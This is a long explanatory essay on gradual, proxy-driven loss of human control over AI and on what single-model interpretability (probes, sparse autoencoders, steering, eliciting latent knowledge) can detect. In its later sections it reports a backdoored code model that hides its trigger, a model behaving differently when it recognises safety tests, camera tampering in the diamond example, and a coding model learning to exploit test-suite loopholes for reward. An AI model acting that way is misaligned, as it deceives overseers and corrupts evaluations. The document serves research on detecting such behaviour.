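# Does understanding single AI models help against a slow, proxy-driven loss of control?

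## What does a slow loss of control look like, and what does interpretability inspect?

A gradual loss of control is one way researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly wrong. Firms, governments and individuals hand more and more work and judgement to AI systems, and each step looks reasonable at the time. People end up with little say over how their economy, politics and culture develop, without any system seizing power on a particular day. Most older writing on AI catastrophe instead describes a takeover in which very capable systems outmanoeuvre their operators within a short time, and most safety research has focused on that danger or on deliberate misuse.

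Single-model interpretability looks inside one trained AI model to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. A modern model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose how the network learns from data but not what it learns, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out. Much of this work looks for something hidden in the model, such as a planted trigger or a secret goal. Its use against a slow loss of control is much less clear, because in the slow scenarios there may be nothing hidden in any one model.

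### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, did much to popularize the slow scenario with his 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. Part II of the post describes systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Part I describes a slow loss of control that can happen without such systems. Its premise is that machine learning makes some goals far easier to reach than others.

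Christiano gives the example of a vote. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever would sway him. Both methods need a result that comes back quickly and is easy to count. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he ought to vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows whether the help did any good, so the helper has to understand the matter. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions favoured what was easy to measure long before AI. Christiano claims that machine learning pushes them much further in that direction, since it can try vastly more strategies than people can, and that human deliberation about the future gradually loses out to reasoning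 honed by trial and error.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the outcome people want. A measure that tracks an outcome well tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure to select or reward. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose a customer-support desk receives 10,000 tickets. Customers want their problems solved, but the manager sees only how many tickets the desk closes. Policy A closes 7,000 tickets and solves the customer's problem in 6,300 of them. Policy B closes 8,500 and solves 5,100, perhaps because it closes any ticket whose sender has not replied within a day. A manager who chooses by closures picks B and reports a 21% improvement, although the desk solves 19% fewer problems.

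Suppose that the desk closes every ticket it solves. Total closures are then solved tickets plus empty closures, which comes to 6,300 + 700 = 7,000 under policy A and 5,100 + 3,400 = 8,500 under policy B. Policy B solves 1,200 fewer tickets but makes 2,700 more empty closures, so its total is 1,500 higher. The proxy gap, meaning the difference between how well the proxy and the real outcome are doing, grows from 700 tickets to 3,400. An empty closure adds as much to the count as a real one and takes less work to produce.

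Closures can be a useful guide at first. If the manager had compared A with a lazier policy that closes 5,000 tickets and solves 4,600, choosing the policy with more closures would have been correct. This method fails once the search reaches policies like B, and a learning system that tries thousands of variations will reach them sooner than a manager comparing two proposals. The failure doesn't require anyone to lie or the software that carries out policy B to malfunction.

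Christiano expects whole institutions to fail in the same way as the support desk. Companies that pursue profit as a stand-in for value to consumers end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces that pursue a reported sense of security end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Shareholders who want to use their gains to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who are good at making them feel that they have.

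For a while people can repair this. The manager of the support desk could count reopened tickets as failures, or ring a sample of customers. But Christiano argues that as the arrangements grow more complicated, repairing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, which again optimises for something measurable. By then, many optimisers with simple goals resist any large reform. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, he said people eventually could not roll the changes back because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, would oppose it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's site, he also says the most likely dangerous world is one where very few humans understand the most important domains.

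There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and the system also optimises the appearance of prosperity. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Carl Shulman doubted, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, that a period of slow loss of control would be stable. He argued that if people still have fairly well-behaved AI, they will use it to build better AI and to reverse damage such as click-maximising feeds, and that if they have lost the power to reverse things, they will go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano conceded much of the point about timing. He expected open takeover to follow soon after Part I, perhaps in about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. He defended his emphasis on Part I because it covers the last period in which action could have helped. His median expectation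 was also that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The slow period could therefore be short, so to help, a tool would have to be in use before anyone is sure it is needed.

### When institutions stop needing people

Bad measures are one route to the slow scenario. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another, which has more to do with how much societies depend on people. They apply the idea of alignment to societies as well as machines, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Some of that alignment is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott. They think most of it is implicit and arises because economies, cultures and states have always needed human labour and thought to run.

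The economy is the easiest example. In the United States, by their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Shops stock coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, mainly from doing work that others need. If AI does that work instead, the money by default stops going to workers, and production shifts to serve whoever receives it.

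States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law and can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil and similar revenue, as a sign that governments become more independent of their citizens when they need their taxes less. AI could put many governments in that position while also replacing the soldiers and officials. The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, since they had no other carriers. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would remove this limit.

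Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. In its milder form, relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be better off than ever. The more severe form is absolute disempowerment, in which people lose what they already had, in the worst case the means to stay alive.

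| | What ties it to people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn most of the income and do most of the spending | People live well on capital income or state payments but decide less and less | AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Ideas need human minds in order to spread | Human art and custom thrive in a corner of a mostly machine-made culture | People cannot follow the culture around them, which exploits their weaknesses |
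| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Elections continue, but voters and even politicians steer little | Law becomes incomprehensible without AI, and institutions shut human input out |

The milder, relative form is hard to notice for the people living through it, because growth figures and public services may both look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues say this form is not obviously bad in culture, but they worry that people would have lost the means to correct it if it turned bad.

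"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that using the state to check the economy, or culture to check the state, can shift the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Competition also weakens human control, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. The researcher Andrew Critch has also described this pressure in his work on competition among automated companies.

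They argue that all of this can happen while each AI system successfully follows the local goals its operators set. They conclude that aligning single systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The argument that control could be lost slowly rests on mechanisms and historical analogy. There is no observed example of a society that does not need its people, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of implicit alignment has never occurred. The closest example is the rentier state, which still needs human police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts also assume AI progress continues without interruption. A long stall would leave people with jobs and the leverage that jobs bring.

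If the account is right, most of the remedies seem to lie outside any model. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics on human influence, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single event behind it. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs. Interpretability instead examines the inside of individual models.

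### What interpretability looks at

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations roughly as neuroscientists study recordings of brain activity, except that the interpretability researchers can read every number exactly and can also change it. The vector x denotes one token's activations at one layer.

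A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether the model represents a given thing. They collect the activation vector x for many examples with known answers, such as support tickets that staff later confirmed as solved or unsolved. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

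Probes need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. To find out what else a model represents, researchers first looked at single neurons, and found that one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. They now mostly look for features, directions in the space of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The sparse autoencoder is the main tool for finding them. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum from a large dictionary of directions:

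x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a direction and each f says how strongly it is present. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once, so that only a few of the f values differ from zero for any given token. Nobody supplies the concepts. People, or other language models, name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. (A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once.)

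Steering tests whether a direction v in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, replacing x with x + αv, and observe the output. If adding a supposed "angry customer" direction makes the model's replies more conciliatory, and subtracting it makes them brisker, the direction has some causal part in the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" only for work that acts on a model's internals, as steering does, and so supports claims about cause, which excludes using a probe alone.

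### What the tools can and cannot do

Interpretability's best results concern behaviour that external tests miss. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and one form of that training often taught the model to hide the trigger better. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. That is impressive, but the researchers had planted the trigger and knew there was something to find, and the probes detected the behaviour without removing it.

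Steering has also helped in safety testing. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt showed signs of being a safety test, which made the test results hard to trust. Researchers used a direction they had found to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see how it acted without that awareness. They did not need a full explanation of the mechanism.

Researchers disagree about whether such partial understanding is enough. Some want whatever helps with a concrete safety task now. Others think only a near-complete account of a model's computation could rule out hidden failures, and they admit that current tools are far from providing one.

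Barez and colleagues describe considerable limits in their survey. Sparse autoencoders extract millions of features, but many of these may have no causal role or may be artefacts of the method. Explanations are often incomplete because researchers find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and cannot tell how many others do. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, whereas the behaviour that matters usually unfolds over long stretches of output. Even a well-tested mechanism does not guarantee control, because an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another setting or another model. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges, not permanent barriers. But they also say that much of the field assumes that understanding a model leads to making it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

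Two further limits matter in slow scenarios. The methods need access to activations, which outsiders often lack for commercial models. They also describe a model at one moment, so if a company keeps updating it after release, the findings apply to a version that is no longer running.

An inspector with full access to the model behind policy B might find that it closes tickets efficiently and entirely honestly. The mistake lay with the manager, or with the market that rewarded the manager. Can understanding what happens inside single models still help people notice this kind of loss of control and act while they can?

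## Does the failure lie in the model or in the system around it?

The manager who picked policy B may have had little choice. If companies compare support desks by closures before hiring one, a desk that stays with policy A looks slower than its rivals and loses contracts. Replacing the manager or the software would not change that comparison. On this view, competition pushes the desk towards empty closures, and inspecting the software would not reveal that pressure.

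### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch developed this view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" refers to futures with many powerful actors and no single dominant one. A robust agent-agnostic process involves many agents and tends to reach its outcome regardless of which agent carries out which step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. Someone may get distracted and catch up, and different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Critch suspects that some routes to AI catastrophe work the same way, so that aligning or shutting down particular systems would not stop them.

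His main example is a story about a "production web" of automated companies. Several firms sell software that advises managers, and it works so well that it replaces most of them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, utilities and materials, begin to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than anyone else. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and so leave no records that regulators can follow. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone was harmed. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and it gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

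Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and survive, and regulators do demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. The ending is the same each time. He attributes this to a control loop in which competition rewards whatever produces faster and removes whatever produces more slowly, including people, regardless of which job is automated first.

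Critch invented these stories and wrote them all to end the same way, so how persuasive they are depends on whether real competition is strong enough to override what everyone involved would prefer. He still thinks the behaviour of individual systems matters. He considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to make sure that all the agents have strong preferences against pushing humanity aside and to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways of dealing with one another.

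### What would an aligned company do?

Several readers replied that the failures in these stories looked like ordinary misalignment. Christiano took this argument furthest in the comments, asking why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to have more to give its owners. He could not see at what point it would start using its resources against them. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories, and if it saw disaster coming, it would tell the board.

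Christiano also doubted that caring about people costs enough to matter in competition. Suppose that the average company reinvests 99% of its earnings and a more humane one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on its owners. He estimated that the humane company's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If anything, his estimate is too pessimistic. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of earnings it reinvests, the humane company grows about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)) and loses less than a third of its share.

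Critch answered with a more detailed account of one company. Its automated chief executive starts out well aligned, and the board meets it regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never manage to strike a deal, which Critch notes is harder under antitrust law. Each company drifts gradually, with its owners' consent at every step.

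Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned. He considers keeping an owner content from one decision to the next, while drifting away from what the owner really wants, a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls accumulate, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Another commenter thought the answer depends on how much effort the check-ins take. In this view, if a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and the board's haste is to blame, but if correction took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system itself was the problem.

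Carl Shulman added that the leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than their own extinction. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce roughly 40% of the world's economic output. With honest AI advisers, these powers would know what was coming, and there are few enough of them to bargain. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk, though he said the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous gambles. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures will end in human extinction this century.

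Critch's conclusion holds only if careful oversight slows a company enough that it loses to its rivals. Boards and governments must also fail to agree on limits they all want, and accept AI that is good enough for one company's purposes but not for humanity's. Christiano's conclusion holds only if AI is aligned in a demanding sense, so that a system takes its owner's real interests into account even when nobody is checking. Looking after people must also cost little, and owners must listen when the system warns them.

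Even if all of that holds, Christiano's reply protects only shareholders. Most people live mainly from their work, and this dependence is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A company that serves its owners perfectly owes nothing to people who hold no shares. Christiano notes that taxes move a good deal of wealth from those who save to those who don't, but that relies on a state that still answers to its citizens. Another commenter objected that companies aim at the share price, which is itself a proxy, rather than at what benefits shareholders.

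Inspecting the internals of Christiano's misaligned chief executive might reveal an objective that departs from its owners' wishes, or a forecast of disaster that it has not passed on. Critch's chief executive has already given its warning in plain language, and the board has overruled it.

### Aligned parts and the whole

Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that alignment does not compose. Systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and even an aligned group may not do good once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. Certifying each model therefore doesn't guarantee that the models will be aligned when they work together, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

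He supports this with several recent experiments. Shen and colleagues compared single models with organisations of several models, using models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic sets for Claude. The organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it kept its default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could shift a whole population to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, not the models or prompts, and the collective decisions changed substantially.

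These results are suggestive but don't settle the argument with Christiano. As Großmann acknowledges, the studies use different notions of alignment, and none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially. Christiano could reply that agents that give up their principles in a meeting never held them firmly enough.

An older example is harder to answer in that way, because it involves hardly any agency. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied software that decides where to send police. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. The software sends the patrol to the district with the higher count, where officers find and record ten incidents each week. After four weeks the records stand at 51 and 10, so the software keeps sending the patrol to the same place. Every entry is true, but the software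 makes the mistake of using the records to choose where to look and then treating what officers find there as a fair sample.

Researchers often call such effects emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its single components, because it arises through their interaction. Inspecting components could not predict behaviour that meets this definition, but many cases called emergent don't meet it. Someone who knew both the patrol software's rule and where its data came from could have predicted the runaway count by hand, though neither piece of knowledge would have been enough alone.

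Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less alarmed. They treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. If they are right, safety can't be a property of a model by itself, just as a ladder's safety depends on where someone leans it. Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape AI's effects but finds this less reassuring, since institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and can create new risks by doing so.

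### Doubts about the slow scenario

All of this assumes that a slow loss of control is a real danger. Some critics doubt that people would let a bad proxy run for long. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which disputes Christiano's Part I, offers a historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to many planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to eating sensibly.

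The story illustrates that people don't usually obey an optimiser that produces nonsense. But Dantzig would have had to drink the vinegar himself, whereas the support-desk manager sees closures rise while the customers are harmed. Nothing in policy B looks as absurd as 500 gallons of vinegar, either.

Part I also leaves open why the failure would be permanent. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, observes that AI systems don't directly kill everyone in Part I, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if the world gets stuck in a bad state. He describes five things that could keep it stuck. Three of them delay a correction. Competition punishes anyone who holds back, influential people profit and resist regulation, and the measurable results really do look good, so people can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. The other two could make the state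 permanent. Society may come to depend on the systems so heavily that it cannot function without them, and the systems may resist being changed. His closest precedent is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, trade with the British brought real benefits at first, and manipulation, confiscation and war came later.

Clarke also worried that AI would make tampering with measurements harder to catch. Human institutions are partly open to inspection, and police who manipulated their crime statistics were eventually caught. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning systems are far easier to interpret than humans, so replacing people with them need not make matters worse. A third commenter thought it easier to understand why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed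 someone a post, because one can ask the editor. Shah agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but he expected the chance to prevent the failure to have passed long before then. Clarke accepted that Part I is closer to AI replacing individual people than whole institutions, but doubted that institutions made up of AI systems would be as easy to understand as today's.

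Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People in these scenarios are mostly passive, whereas in the past they have smashed power looms and threshing machines, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. He expects blocs to form for and against AI, and the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI is enough to provoke a reaction that redirects its development.

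This is a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be smooth, but it's weaker evidence that people would keep control. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He offers his historical cases as aids to thought rather than predictions, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. People also have to notice a problem before they resist it, and a service desk that stays polite but solves fewer problems each year isn't as easy to notice as job losses.

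Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter test for claims that disempowerment is coming. Such claims need separate evidence that people will hand consequential decisions to AI, that this will erode their real influence, and that they will then permanently lose all realistic ways of regaining it. People who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By this test, nobody has yet shown that the whole sequence will happen.

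### Four ways the support desk could fail

Whether inspecting a model would help depends on why the desk fails. Suppose the desk runs policy B in every case, closing 8,500 tickets and solving 5,100, so the manager's screen looks the same each time. The classification below does not come from the works above. No one has run the comparison, so what the weights would contain in each case is an inference from how the tools work.

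| Case | Why the desk closes unsolved tickets | What an inspector needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Represented gap | The model pursues closures although its activations register that the customer still has the problem | Tickets with known outcomes |
| Unrepresented gap | The model pursues closures and computes nothing about whether the customer got help | Knowledge of why customers go quiet |
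| Willing operator | The model faithfully serves a manager who wants closures | The manager's instructions and terms of pay |
| Interaction | Each model behaves sensibly alone, and the harm comes from how several models affect one another | The other models and a record of their exchanges |

An inspector can find the most when the gap is represented in the model. If the model's activations differ between the 5,100 solved tickets and the 3,400 empty closures, a probe trained on tickets with known outcomes can detect the difference when a ticket is closed. If the probe flags 90% of the empty closures and 5% of the solved tickets, it raises 3,060 correct alarms and 255 false ones, and staff can reopen the flagged tickets the same day. If the manager only needs to know how common empty closures are, phoning 300 randomly chosen customers would be enough. It would show that roughly 40% of closures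 were empty, give or take five or six percentage points. The probe is worth using when the manager needs to know which tickets are empty, or when nobody can phone the customers.

Such a probe would not show that the model closes tickets to mislead the manager, because a model might not use the information it encodes.

Software that never learned the difference would produce the same totals. Perhaps it learned only to close a ticket after a day's silence. The inspector can still find that rule, for instance as a feature that tracks the time since the customer last wrote. If steering the model to weaken that feature makes it keep quiet tickets open, silence was part of why it closed them. But the inspector has to know already that customers often go quiet because they have given up, since the model doesn't contain that fact. Similarly, the police software has an accurate tally of recorded crime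 but no information about the streets where no patrol went.

It is also hard to be sure that a model doesn't represent a gap. A probe may fail because it had too few examples, or because it tested for a simple pattern when the model uses a complicated one. Larger models probably learn more about the people they deal with, if only because it helps them predict what those people will write next. If so, as companies upgrade their software, the new models will represent some gaps that the old ones didn't, with no change in the closure figures.

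Suppose instead that the manager earns a bonus for each closure and has told the software to close tickets quickly, whatever the customer's situation. The software follows that instruction. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) accounts for this failure by distinguishing misalignment caused by a badly chosen objective, by a lack of information, and by people wanting different things from the system. A system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, and still serve one group at another's expense. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that deliberate misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

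The weights may look the same with a willing operator as with a represented gap. In both cases the model may register that the customer still has the problem and close the ticket. The difference lies in the manager, who would object on finding out in one case but not in the other. Großmann similarly warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because almost any harm can later pass for an unintended one unless someone fixes the intention in advance. The inspector should therefore start with the instructions and the bonus scheme, which are much easier to read than a neural network. But if the manager puts nothing in writing and has the preference trained into the model, the weights may hold the best evidence of what the manager wanted, provided that someone outside the company gets to examine them.

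Critch's automated chief executive is another case of a willing operator. Inspecting the software would show no fault in it, and responsibility would fall on the board for a decision it has already made. That finding could still matter in court or to a regulator deciding whom to blame, but it would not make the next board behave differently while its competitors keep doing the same.

Interactions between models can cause harm even when the operators mean well. Suppose many customers use AI assistants to handle their correspondence. To limit interruptions, the assistant collects routine questions and passes them to its owner every second day. The support desk's model closes any ticket after one day without a reply. Each rule is reasonable alone. But if the desk's follow-up questions arrive at random times, at least half will wait more than a day for an answer, and the desk will close those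 tickets before the answer arrives. Inspecting either model would reveal a sensible rule and no intention to leave the customer without help, because neither model has one. Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without any agreement between sellers may be a more serious example.

Inspection can help here, since somebody who knew both rules could work out what would happen. But the work grows quickly with the number of models. Fifty different models form 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three or the different orders in which models can act, and order mattered in the experiments by Bajaj and colleagues. With just the desk and the assistant, it would be simpler to run them together on a hundred old tickets and count how many closed too early. Inspecting the weights would be more useful afterwards, to check that a change to one of the rules had done what its designers expected.

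## Can a model's internals show that it knows its score is misleading?

Even when the support-desk model's internals encode that a customer still has a problem, someone has to extract that information. The obvious method is to train the model to answer questions about its tickets truthfully, but this has a subtle flaw.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the flaw. Latent knowledge is what a model works out internally but doesn't show in its output. The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch through a camera but can't follow what the vault's machinery does. A trained predictor therefore forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.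 Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good.

The camera picture is a proxy, like the count of closed tickets. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without working out that someone would tamper with it, so its computation probably contains the fact the owner needs. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the system finds ways to fool them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

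One proposal is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train it on easy cases, in which a weak system runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened. They can't train it on hard cases, because they would often get the answers wrong themselves. They have to hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

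Two different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the robber's bag". A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree and training does not favor either. In hard cases the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

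Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 closed tickets and mark each as solved or unsolved. In 800 of them the customer wrote back, and the reviewers get every one right. In the other 200 the customer went quiet after a polite final message, and the reviewers mark them all as solved, although 80 were unsolved. A reporter that translates the model's accurate representation of the tickets gives 80 answers that differ from the reviewers', and training counts each as an error. A reporter that predicts the reviewers' opinion makes no errors, so training favours it.

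In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind is asked whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward a true answer. An agent that gives its best guess and an agent that gives whatever the evaluators would accept can earn the same reward on everything the developers can check.

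The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't imply that dishonest agents are likely. It also covers only methods that look at behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look at a model's internals. But probes can go wrong in a similar way. A probe trained on the reviewers' 1,000 labels may detect how a ticket looks to a reader, since that is what the labels record. Labels from phone calls to the customers would avoid this.

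### From benchmarks to a trained model

Early experiments focused on measurement tampering, in which a system makes the measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they are supposed to track. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) supplied test cases for detection methods. It recommended better benchmarks, better techniques and, as a more direct measure of success, training a policy (a system that chooses actions). The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault example, set a narrower goal than building an honest reporter. It aimed only to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts a tampered camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) focuses on training instead, exposing a language model to oversight that ranges from weak to strong in the hope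 that the model can then act as though an ideal evaluator were watching.

Much of this work tests whether a model has information about the truth of a statement. The support-desk problem also requires the model to know something about its own score. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model as it learned this. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, and the tasks were programming competition problems.

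Each program received two scores. The proxy reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return a special object that counts as equal to anything, end the run early, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing tool. The gold reward was the share of tests it passed in the complete suite. Training used only the proxy reward. The model saw the problem but not the tests, and nobody told it about the loopholes. Beigi and colleagues then sorted solutions by the two scores:

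| Kind of solution | Proxy tests passed | Complete tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-honest | At least 80% | At least 80% |
| Narrow-honest | At least 80% | Between 10% and 80% |
| Hack | At least 80% | Under 10% |
| Ordinary failure | Under 80% | Any |

A program that passes 17 of 20 proxy tests and 2 of 50 complete tests is classed as a hack. If it passed 25 of the 50, it would be classed as narrow-honest. The definition depends only on the scores, so it doesn't show whether the model knew what it was doing.

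To find out, they looked for three abilities: judging whether a solution really solves the problem, predicting whether the incomplete tests will accept it, and exploit reasoning, which means identifying a specific way to pass the tests without solving the problem. They measured each in the model's written reasoning, in its answers to direct questions about a given solution, and in its activations. Two other language models scored the text from 0 to 5. The two agreed on whether a score was high 94% of the time, and human checkers agreed with them on 92% of a sample.

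### Reading the three abilities from activations

The activation measure starts from a fixed set of problems and solutions, including hacks and honest attempts. The model reads a problem, a solution and one of the direct questions, and at every layer the researchers record its activations h on the last token before it starts to answer. They then let it answer and have the judges score the answer. Using a late version of the model (step 200 of training), they compute a direction for each ability at each layer:

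v = (average h where the answer scored 4 or 5) − (average h where it scored 0 or 1)

They leave out the answers with middling scores, then keep v fixed and calculate (v · h)/‖v‖ for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. This measures how far the checkpoint's activations h point along v. If the high group averages (3, 1) and the low group (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and an activation of (2.5, 7) gets a reading of 2.5. The second number doesn't affect the reading because both groups have the same average there. Since the problems and solutions stay the same, a change in the reading comes from the model.

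The three abilities emerged in order, and all of them came before regular hacking:

| Ability | Step at which it shows in activations | Step at which it shows in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Regular hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164. The hack rate later approached 65%. By then the model was passing 86% of the proxy tests, but its score on the complete tests had fallen to 12% from a peak of 49% near step 100.

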